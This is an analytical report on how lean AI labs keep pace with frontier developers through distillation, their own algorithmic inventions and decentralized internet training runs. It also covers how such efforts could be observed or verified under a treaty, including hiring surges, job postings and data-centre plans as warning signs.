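Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly training their models on the outputs of Anthropic's model Claude, in violation of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. By Anthropic's account, the labs mainly wanted Claude's skills in coding, tool use and reasoning through long tasks.

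Distillation is also an ordinary technique that leading labs use to make smaller versions of their own models. As Lichtenberg (2026) noted in Fortune, the accusations are part of a long debate about where normal industry practice becomes fraud. Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attribution, but its post does not include the underlying records. Anthropic also has a stake, because it supports export controls on chips and argued in the same post that distillation had made the controls look less effective than they are.

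DeepSeek had answered a similar suspicion about an earlier model, V3. It says in *DeepSeek-R1* that it pretrained V3 on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from those models indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not include such text on purpose. Any lab training on the recent web therefore gets some help from the leaders' models, even if it doesn't intend to. DeepSeek's explanation doesn't address Anthropic's accusation, which concerns Claude.

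Experiments with R1 itself show how much distillation can do. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train versions of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model, and Epoch AI compiled the results:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
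| Distilled, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the 32-billion model kept most of its teacher's score with a twentieth of the size. Epoch AI found that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on the science test, and by a factor of a hundred or more on another mathematics test. This difference suggests that a result on one benchmark is weak evidence of general ability. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts compute several-fold but less than tenfold over a broad range of skills. One of its reasons is that Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used other methods besides distillation, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving from distillation alone.

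A lab doesn't need many outputs to distil a model. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. That would be about 7,700 tokens per exchange, a rate at which Moonshot would have obtained 26 billion and DeepSeek about 1.2 billion. MiniMax had by far the most exchanges, yet its model that February was further behind the frontier than Moonshot's latest. The comparison is rough because the labs could also have used other companies' models, but it suggests that what a lab does with the data matters more than how much it collects.

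The dispute continued with Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could have used those outputs only in about the last six weeks of training. thezvi thinks distillation was clearly part of K3's success but "nothing close to the whole story".

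Distillation also can't replace a lab's own reinforcement learning. To carry out long tasks reliably, a model has to practise them and learn from its own mistakes, and the lab has to build simulated settings where it can do this. Distillation reduces the compute and data a lean lab needs, but the lab still needs people who can run the training.

### Methods that lean labs originated

Lean labs have developed new techniques as well as borrowed them. Epoch AI cites two of DeepSeek's inventions, GRPO and V2's compressed attention, as examples of great research taste. Moonshot based K3 on two of its own inventions: Kimi Delta Attention, which changes how information moves along a text, and Attention Residuals, which changes how it moves between the model's layers. With R1-Zero, DeepSeek was also the first to publish that a model could learn to reason without human examples, though OpenAI may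 already have known this.

Moonshot has adopted DeepSeek's attention design, and Nvidia has adopted DeepSeek's communication code. The leading American labs rarely describe their methods, so it is much harder to tell what they have taken. They can read DeepSeek's papers, and they have probably found something useful there. They did copy one of DeepSeek's product decisions. Its chatbot showed users R1's reasoning, and according to thezvi, this forced other labs to show their models' reasoning.

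A shortage of chips may even encourage invention. Epoch AI suggests that a lab with small training runs can risk one on an untested design, while a failed run would cost a leading lab many times as much. But a small lab also has fewer chips for testing whether a design still works at a larger scale, and some methods barely help in small runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A lab that could afford only the smaller run might drop the idea.

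Most of the lean labs' known inventions made existing capabilities cheaper. The biggest steps to new capabilities, including transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. This may be because the leaders have better researchers, or because they could afford more experiments. The record doesn't show which, since no lean lab has had a leader's computing budget.

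### Whether the leaders' hidden methods are pulling ahead

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures showing how the company's pretraining loss has changed since 2023. Labs normally keep such figures secret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning.

Kaplan also said that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in AI capability in recent years, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes in detail. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Kaplan thinks a lab could perhaps stay at the frontier without exceeding that amount in any single run. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research,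 because running experiments, generating artificial training data and doing reinforcement learning use so much of it.

In a discussion started by backslashN (2026), the forum user Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. For Anthropic's other models, the gap in training compute between leaders and followers may be smaller than it seemed. Moonshot probably pretrained K3 with 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a model trained with just under 10²⁶ FLOP would have used at most ten times as much. If the leaders are ahead mainly because of better methods, a follower that learns those methods can catch up without much more compute, but one that cannot learn them will stay behind even with more chips.

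The step from GPT-4o to o1 shows how much a method can improve a model. The two models had nearly the same pretraining loss, but on Anthropic's version of Epoch's capability index GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, that 15.5-point gap is about 13 months of progress. OpenAI described the general idea in public, and DeepSeek was able to follow. If OpenAI had used o1 only internally, DeepSeek would not have had that hint.

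The hidden part of the leaders' know-how appears to be growing. Anthropic's pretraining loss was 0.279 for three models released between June 2024 and February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 and 0.225 for an internal model in November. It fell almost as much in the last seven months as in the previous 22. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Followers can't learn training methods from these figures, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still hesitated to release his company's numbers because they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

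The leaders also have research tools that followers lack. METR estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) attributes less than half of it to AI and much of the rest to more computing power for experiments. The leaders have an advantage under either explanation, because they have the strongest internal models and the largest clusters.

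However, METR did not find an equal acceleration in OpenAI's capability scores, so the faster fall in loss may matter less than it appears. The lean labs' lag had not grown by the summer of 2026 either, when K3 came closer to the frontier than any earlier Moonshot model. A follower can learn more about post-training than about pretraining from a rival's outputs, which may be why K3's pretraining seemed further behind than its post-training. The leaders' hidden know-how is therefore probably growing, mainly in pretraining, but it had not yet increased the lean labs' lag on public tests.

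### If the leaders went silent

Suppose OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stopped publishing research and releasing new models tomorrow, but carried on working. A lean lab half a year behind them would be little affected at first. It would know what the last public models could do, and it would still have the existing papers, the open-weight models and any model outputs it had collected. It could probably match those public models within a year.

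After that, it would have to choose its own direction. Tadepalli uses a simple model of research, which comes from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI systems. A lab with as much research labour as a leader but a tenth of the computing would progress at 35% of the leader's speed (0.1^0.45), so it would need 17 months to make the progress that the leader makes in six. If it also had only a tenth of the labour, it would need five years. DeepSeek and Moonshot probably fall between the two, since their research teams are more than a tenth the size of the leaders' but their AI assistants are weaker.

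These figures assume each lab works alone. If five lean labs each had a tenth of a leader's computing, together matched its labour, and shared all their results without duplicating work, they would progress 73% as fast as the leader and need only about eight months. Chinese labs already publish much of what they learn, so some pooling is realistic, but five competing companies would certainly duplicate a lot of work.

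Moonshot's record suggests that lean labs' progress would slow but not stop if the leading labs went silent. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which it released a year earlier. That is not far below the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites for pretraining across the field. But Moonshot made that gain while it could study the leaders' newest models. A lean lab would also get no warning when training methods changed. Without o1, DeepSeek might have put most of its chips into a larger version of V3 and treated reinforcement learning as a side project for another year.

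A secret project that began after a treaty had halted AI development would have nearly everything that has helped the lean labs, if it aimed only to match the best models already released. To go further, it would have to set the frontier itself, which no lean lab has yet shown it can do.

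## Training over the internet by small collectives

Some groups smaller than the lean labs, with no large cluster of their own, have pretrained language models by pooling chips in many places over the internet. The reports on the two best-documented runs have twelve and nine authors. However, the models from these runs were more than two years behind the frontier, and the larger run used only about a seventh of the compute DeepSeek used for V3. The runs show that a very small team can manage modest pretraining, but they provide little evidence about whether such a team could train a frontier model.

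### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the simplest set-up, every server trains a full copy of the model, and the servers combine their adjustments after each batch of text. Each server therefore has to send and receive at least one number per parameter, thousands of times. Fast cables in a data centre can handle this traffic, but internet connections are too slow for it.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what would happen if people tried to train DeepSeek-V3 this way over home connections, which typically upload about 60 megabits per second. Sending and receiving one number for each of V3's 671 billion parameters, at 32 bits per number, would take

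2 × 671 billion × 32 / 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. V3's training had roughly 235,000 batches, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Most of the collectives use some version of a method from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for long periods and combine the results only occasionally. One round has five steps:

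1. Every worker, which can be one server or a whole cluster, starts with the same parameters, θ.
2. Each worker trains its copy on its own share of the data for H steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each worker subtracts its new parameters, θᵢ, from θ to find how far they have moved.
4. The k workers exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimizer, uses Δ to update θ, and every worker starts the next round from the result.

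Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00 and four workers finish with 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92. Simple averaging would set the parameter to 0.91, a decrease (Δ) of 0.09. DiLoCo's outer optimizer also uses momentum, which adds some of the movement from earlier rounds, so if the parameter has been falling for several rounds, it can end up below 0.91. In Douillard and colleagues' tests, simple averaging did poorly and momentum gave the best results.

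In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight workers trained a 150-million-parameter model and exchanged adjustments every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, where lower means better at predicting text. Perplexity was 15.30 for eight workers that exchanged adjustments after every step and 16.23 for one worker alone. With DiLoCo, it was only 2.9% worse when workers exchanged adjustments every 1,000 steps than when they did so every 50.

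These models were tiny, with at most 400 million parameters, and later work found that training becomes less efficient when it is split among more workers. According to Epoch AI, going from one worker to eight has about the same effect as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that loss recurs with each further eightfold increase, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

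### INTELLECT-1 and the 400-fold saving

Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used DiLoCo to train a 10-billion-parameter model, 25 times larger than any in the original experiments. Thirty contributors on three continents supplied computing power to train it on 1 trillion tokens (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*). The run lasted 42 days in October and November 2024, with up to 112 H100 chips working at once.

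Without DiLoCo, each server would have had to send 10 billion numbers of 4 bytes each, or 40 gigabytes, after every training step. Connections between the sites ran at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, so each transfer would have taken between 80 seconds and 11 minutes. The calculations for a step took 23 seconds, so the chips would have been idle most of the time.

The team made two changes. Servers exchanged updates every 100 steps instead of every step, and they sent each number in 8 bits instead of 32. Over 100 steps, a server then sent 10 gigabytes instead of 4,000:

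100 × (32 / 8) = 400-fold less traffic

INTELLECT-1's servers trained for 38 minutes, then exchanged updates. The exchange usually took about eight minutes when the sites were on three continents, or under two minutes when all were in the United States. Utilization was 36% to 41%, compared with 43% without any exchange. That is close to the 39% DeepSeek achieved with V3, although INTELLECT-1's simpler design is easier to run efficiently.

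The model itself was weak. It scored 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge on which random guessing gets 25%. Meta's first 13-billion-parameter Llama, trained on the same number of tokens and released in early 2023, scored 46.9%.

### Later runs

Nous Research, another American company, built a network called Psyche. The company first tested the approach on a 15-billion-parameter model in 2024, according to its post *ANNOUNCING NOUS PSYCHE ON SOLANA*. It then trained Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model, in what its post *The Next Phase of Psyche* called the largest distributed pretraining run up to that point. The same post said the company was moving "from provability to performance" and would train several new models in parallel.

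The largest run with detailed results is Covenant-72B. Covenant AI organized it on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for contributing computing power, and anyone with suitable hardware could join without permission. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed during the run, with an average of 17 in each round. Each needed a server with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which is far more computing power than a home computer has.

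Because strangers could submit faulty or copied updates, Covenant AI's software tested whether an update improved the model's predictions and excluded the bad ones. It also compressed the updates much further than INTELLECT-1's did. From every 4,096 numbers, a worker sent only the 64 largest. Each took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so the saving was

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × 14) ≈ 146-fold

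Workers kept the remainder of each update and added it to the next one, so small changes were delayed rather than lost. They exchanged updates only every 30 steps, which brought the total reduction in communication to about 4,400-fold.

Even so, each update was about 2 gigabytes, and in a round with 20 workers, each had to download the other 19 updates. Lidin and colleagues give a download limit of 500 megabits per second. At that speed the downloads would take ten minutes, but they report an exchange time of 70 seconds. The participants probably had connections of around 4 gigabits per second, and Lidin and colleagues may have written megabits where they meant megabytes.

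Lidin and colleagues tested the three models and Meta's Llama 2-70B, from July 2023, in the same way. The compute figures for the first three are calculated with the usual rule of thumb.

| Model | Report or checkpoint | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU, without examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
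| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2-70B (one company's cluster) | 2023 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.1 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Consilience did no better than guessing on MMLU, although it scored 76% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Covenant-72B was far better and roughly matched Llama 2-70B overall. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, described it as a model people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024.

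Another group, Pluralis Research, divides the model among participants so that nobody needs enough memory for all of it. Epoch AI reports that Pluralis trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way with volunteers. In *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos announced a 100-billion-parameter run that also splits the model into stages across the internet. Many researchers considered this approach hopeless when the company launched its network in June 2025. However, a high parameter count doesn't make a model strong, as Consilience shows.

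### Models that were not pretrained over the internet

These groups' other models can make internet pretraining look more successful than it has been. Prime Intellect's next model, described in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), started from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model Alibaba had already trained. Prime Intellect added reinforcement learning over the internet, using a modified version of DeepSeek's GRPO.

Reinforcement learning is easier to distribute than pretraining because much of the work consists of generating answers. Each server can do this alone, and the answers are still useful if the server's copy of the model is a few steps out of date. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 servers took part in Prime Intellect's distributed run, and generating answers took four times as much compute as updating the model. Prime Intellect then post-trained INTELLECT-3 on a centralized system.

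Nous Research has also worked on existing models. *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes post-training the same model twice, once conventionally and once on 24 Psyche servers. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) presents a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B that Nous trained further to "reinforce Western values". Alibaba did the pretraining, so Arete's abilities are mostly evidence of Alibaba's know-how.

Teutonic-I, from August 2026, was pretrained through a 70-day contest, described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Participants in many places separately tried to improve the current best version, without pooling their chips. A new version replaced it only if it clearly predicted text better, which happened in 203 of 2,163 attempts. Such a contest needs hardly any communication, but most of the computing goes into versions that lose.

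### Distance from the frontier

Epoch AI thinks xAI's Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, in February 2025. A run of that size takes about 1,700 times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and about 210 times as much as the later Covenant-72B. Kimi K3's pretraining probably took 20 to 40 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI knew of, took about 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

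In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute of internet training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold a year and close after

years = ln(gap) / ln(20 / 5)

At those rates, closing a 2,000-fold gap would take five and a half years, which is also Epoch's estimate. But the first runs were very small, and growth seems to have slowed since. Covenant-72B took eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, and Covenant AI reported it about 16 months later, a rate of roughly fivefold a year. At that rate the gap would not shrink. To stay on the trend of 20-fold growth a year, somebody would have had to complete a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP by November 2026. Orion-100B would have needed at least 40 trillion training tokens to reach that, more than DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

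Epoch AI thinks gathering enough chips is a harder problem than slow connections, because developers have yet to combine all the known ways of reducing traffic. Covenant-72B's network processed about 160,000 tokens a second, or 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, going by the figures in Lidin and colleagues' paper. Epoch gives a figure 13 times higher, but at that speed the run would have taken six days. Covenant's team launched the run on 12 September 2025, according to Templar Research's *Checkpoint One*, and Epoch described it as still going in late December. A frontier data centre, which by Epoch's estimate can do 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, could do all of Covenant-72B's arithmetic in about half an hour.

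Epoch AI looked at two earlier successes to judge how much larger such networks could become. Folding@home, in which volunteers donated computing time to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A network of that size could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly enough to pretrain Kimi K3. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same sum spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch concludes that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

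The upper end seems optimistic. Bitcoin grew because its participants earned money, and the owners of AI chips can already earn money by renting them to companies. Payment in cryptocurrency is also unreliable. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%* reports that the network's currency fell sharply when its best-known AI team left. Institutions might be a steadier source of chips. AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* proposes that they train a shared model, but it is still only a plan.

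### Know-how without enough chips

Only a small minority of the participants in these projects are experts. Most supply servers and run software that someone else wrote. The INTELLECT-1 paper has twelve authors, including seven at Prime Intellect and three at Arcee, the lab that later built Trinity Large. The engineering was demanding. To make compression fast enough, the team wrote code 60 times faster than the standard version, and continually measured the connections between sites to find the best route for the data.

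The work also required judgement during training. When Covenant-72B stopped improving late in its run, the team reduced the size of the outer updates, which helped. When four of INTELLECT-1's 12 active servers dropped out at the same time, its team went back to an earlier saved version of the model. These are small examples of the tacit knowledge that larger labs need.

However, the collectives had a lot of help. DiLoCo came from a leading lab, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B both used designs based on Meta's Llama 3, and INTELLECT-1's post-training used outputs from Llama 3.1-405B. Their training was also inefficient by current standards. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2-70B with about 60% of its compute, but almost three years later. At the threefold yearly gain in pretraining efficiency that MIRI cites, a lab using up-to-date methods could have matched it with about 5% of Llama 2-70B's compute.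 Slow connections and a simple design explain some of the difference, so it can't all be due to a lack of skill.

A better test is to give a small team enough chips. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a project that grew from one full-time employee to ten in about a year. In August 2026 it began pretraining a mixture-of-experts model with 23 billion active parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B and three-quarters as much as DeepSeek-V3. The team received this computing power as a gift rather than collecting it from volunteers. The donor was the foundation of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and his wife Lori, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026).

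Hall wrote in September that the run was going "almost boringly well", and an earlier Marin model had come within 1% of its predicted loss. Marin is therefore good evidence that ten employees can manage a run almost as large as V3's, although outsiders also contribute to such open projects. It is not yet evidence that they can match V3's quality, let alone the frontier, because pretraining was not due to finish until 1 December and a model can meet its predicted loss but still perform poorly on practical tasks.

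Bittensor had the opposite problem in 2026, when it kept its network but lost Covenant AI's team. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that a replacement team promised a trillion-parameter run for May. In August, that part of the network produced Teutonic-I, a model with 10 billion parameters. This fits the view that chips are of limited use without experts, but the network may also have lost money and contributors when the team left.

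### How easy the runs are to observe

The collectives are currently among the easiest AI developers to watch. Prime Intellect showed INTELLECT-1's progress on a public dashboard, Covenant-72B left records on a blockchain, and Marin publishes its data, design and predictions while the model trains. An inspector could have joined Covenant-72B as a participant. The collectives are open partly on principle and partly because a project that needs strangers' chips has to advertise.

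Finding out who took part is harder. Jaghouar and colleagues thank many of INTELLECT-1's contributors by their online nicknames, and Lidin and colleagues could count only account numbers, which can change owners. This matters less to a verifier than it seems, because the people with the know-how put their names on the papers.

A secret project could use the same methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, distinguishes community training from runs that a single company spreads over several of its own data centres, as some frontier developers have already done. A government could also divide its chips among sites too small to attract attention. If Epoch's 1.5-fold penalty holds for a model as large as V3, repeating V3's run at eight sites would take about 3,100 chips like DeepSeek's instead of 2,048, or fewer than 400 per site. The traffic would be hard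 to pick out, because Covenant-72B's workers each downloaded only about 200 megabits per second on average and INTELLECT-1's servers used an encrypted private network.

The 2025 draft treaty on superintelligence would restrict research on such training methods, which Scher describes as a danger to the verification system itself.

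## Hiring surges as a warning sign

xAI began recruiting publicly 19 months before Grok 3, and Meta's new lab did so nine months before its first competitive model. But both companies had announced their goals, and no hiring surge came before DeepSeek's R1 or Moonshot's Kimi K3. Hiring is a fairly good sign that a well-known company is trying to build a frontier model, but it is a poor way to find a secret project.

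### xAI, from twelve founders to Grok 3

Elon Musk's plans for an AI company began to leak in February 2023, according to ETCentric's *Musk Staffs xAI with Execs from Top Technology Companies* (2023). Musk hinted for months at a rival to ChatGPT and announced xAI on 12 July (McBride, 2023). The founding team had 12 people, according to digit.fyi's *Elon Musk Launches New Artificial Intelligence Startup, xAI*. They had worked at places including DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Research, Microsoft Research and Tesla, and some had contributed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

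These careers largely explain how xAI caught up so fast: it hired people who already knew how to train near-frontier models. Its speed is therefore easier to reconcile with Rao's belief that few people can do this work. Anyone tracking where employees of the leading labs went next would have seen several of them join the same start-up.

By November 2023, Fortune (2023) could use LinkedIn profiles to list xAI's staff and their previous jobs. Besides the founders, the list included Xiao Sun, a research scientist from Meta, and Fabio Aguilera-Convers, who had managed data annotation for Tesla's driver-assistance system. In June 2024, xAI's plan for a large computing cluster in Memphis became public, and the company began training there the next month. It released Grok 3 in February 2025.

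The warning time of a sign is the time from the day it became public to the day the model came out:

| Public sign | Date | Months before Grok 2 (August 2024) | Months before Grok 3 (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leaks | February 2023 | 18 | 24 |
| Announcement of the founders | July 2023 | 13 | 19 |
| Staff list from LinkedIn profiles | November 2023 | 9 | 15 |
| News of the Memphis site | June 2024 | 2 | 8 |
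| Start of training in Memphis | July 2024 | 1 | 7 |

The table includes Grok 2 because, by xAI's own tests, it was already close to that summer's best models. Counting it as frontier-class shortens the warning time by six months. Under a treaty that banned large training runs, verifiers would have even less time because they would need to act before the run began. The founders' announcement came a year before training started in Memphis, but news of the site came only a month or two before.

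The earliest signs were also the least specific. In July 2023, outsiders could not tell whether xAI would reach the frontier or give up, as Inflection and Adept did within a year. The Memphis cluster made the scale of the project much clearer, but by then the cluster was nearly ready to run.

The names of xAI's founders were probably a better warning sign than its headcount would have been. The company seems to label much of its own training data, so its staff could grow a lot without any new researchers. Details of its management came too late to serve as a warning, since Beltran (2025) published a chart of xAI's top managers in March 2025, weeks after Grok 3 came out.

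### Later entrants compared

| Developer | Public hiring sign | Model that followed | Months | Frontier-class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | June 2025 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 9 | About four months behind |
| Meta | June 2025 | Muse Wonder, October 2026 | 15 | Yes, on standard benchmarks |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | 17 | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | – | – | Releases cannot show it |
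| DeepSeek | June 2026 | None yet that new staff could have shaped | – | Too early to say |

Meta's hiring is the best test, because the company said in advance what its recruits were for. On 30 June 2025, less than three months after Llama 4 disappointed, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told staff in a memo that a new group would start work on models "to get to the frontier in the next year or so". He named 11 recruits in the memo, which Fortune (2025) published. Seven had built models at OpenAI, two had worked on Google's Gemini, one came from Anthropic and one had worked at Google and a start-up.

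Semafor inferred from the recruits' résumés that Meta was building reasoning models that could handle voice and images. Muse Spark, released nine months after the memo, was Meta's first reasoning model and accepted images. But the inference was a safe guess, since Meta's main rivals already had such models.

Muse Spark was competitive but not the best. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model scored 89.5% on a graduate-level science test, compared with 93% to 94% for the leaders, and that Meta admitted it was weaker at coding and long tasks. In July, Fortune (2026) found that an updated version still trailed the best American models on one coding measure.

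Muse Wonder followed on 12 October 2026, 15 months after Zuckerberg's estimate of a "year or so". Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's lab, called the new models "true frontier models" in an interview for *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). Meta's own claim is not enough evidence, because the company has admitted using specially tuned versions of Llama 4 to get better published scores. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026), an outside assessment, ranked the new models behind only Claude Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and about level with GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

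The recruits' names also became public early enough to serve as a warning. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) dates the start of the company's overhaul to 14 months before the release, or about August 2025, some six weeks after the memo. Meta's plan to spend $64 billion to $72 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2025, up from $28 billion in 2023, would also have led observers to expect a new attempt. The hiring showed that Meta was replacing its methods as well as buying chips. According to Kahn, Meta says its new methods could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute.

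Thinking Machines Lab looked at least as promising as xAI had. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 with a team that included former OpenAI colleagues. Its first large model came 17 months later. *Inkling* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 41 billion active parameters, pretrained on 45 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, pretraining took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within the range estimated for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced a day later.

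But Thinking Machines said that Inkling was not the strongest model available, open or closed (箫, 2026, *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型*). Its design drew on DeepSeek-V3, and its post-training used data generated by Kimi K2.5. Lambert's harsher comparison is that, without two American models released in October, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. The recruiting had therefore correctly signaled a large training run, but not a frontier model. The company may not have been aiming for one, since it was trying to balance performance against cost and wanted customers to adapt the model to their own needs.

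Safe Superintelligence shows why release dates are not always a fair test of a lab. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Fortune reports that Meta thought well enough of the company to try to buy it before hiring researchers one by one. If a secret government project or a lab with such a plan releases nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it has failed or is keeping a strong model to itself.

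### DeepSeek's expansion came after its success

DeepSeek's plan to at least double every department came 17 months after it released R1, too late to be a warning sign of the models that made the company famous. The hiring surge was mostly a result of those models and the money they attracted. DeepSeek raised about 51 billion yuan (roughly $7 billion) in the same month as the plan, its first outside funding.

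The June notice covered 33 kinds of job, from research and computing infrastructure to corporate functions, according to TechNode. DeepSeek promised recruits its most important work from the start, AsiaOne reported. The 150 or so posts that followed in September covered a narrower range. Cui Tianyi, who leads the team building DeepSeek's coding agent, said that data, training tasks, agents and users were all increasing sharply, so the company had to upgrade or rewrite its back-end systems.

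On 27 October, people familiar with DeepSeek told 凤凰网科技 that the company was expanding quickly and showing investors growth plans that included a much larger team. They gave no headcount. In late November, 新浪财经's *DeepSeek全部门翻倍招人，AI人才缺口真这么大吗？* (2026) described further recruiting, this time for work on agents that do office tasks or operate a computer. The progress reports differ on how far the expansion had got.

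DeepSeek's starting headcount is uncertain too. A person close to the company told 凤凰网科技 in June that it had never had more than 200 staff, over half of them working on algorithms. That is hard to believe of a company whose V4 report has nearly 300 authors, unless the figure leaves out a lot of people. The announced doubling would bring DeepSeek to 400 staff if it started with 200, or 800 if it started with 400.

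DeepSeek released a new version of V4 Pro seven weeks after the June notice and V4.1-Flash in September, but both came too soon for most of the new staff to have had much influence. If the interval at DeepSeek is similar to those at Meta and xAI, a model that the recruits helped design might appear between March 2027 and January 2028. Export controls could delay it no matter how many people DeepSeek hires.

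DeepSeek's most useful vacancies for a verifier may have been those for people to plan and build a data centre in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. The advertisements revealed the location more than two months before 凤凰网 carried a report that the company planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips there to run its models. Neither company had publicly confirmed the report.

### What job postings can show

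The leading labs keep their plans secret but have to advertise many of their jobs. In March 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* by Denain and Hutcheson, two contributors to Epoch AI's newsletter, sorted the vacancies at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind by kind of work. The table shows shares of all open roles at two of these labs.

| Kind of role | Anthropic | OpenAI |
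|---|---|---|
| Sales and related work, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Sales and related work, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Helping customers adopt AI (part of sales) | 11% | 17% |
| Research | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI had about 700 job openings, based on the 21 for designing its own chips, which made up 3% of the total. Roughly 200 were in sales and only about 50 were in research, so a rise in the total would be weak evidence of how hard OpenAI was working on its next model.

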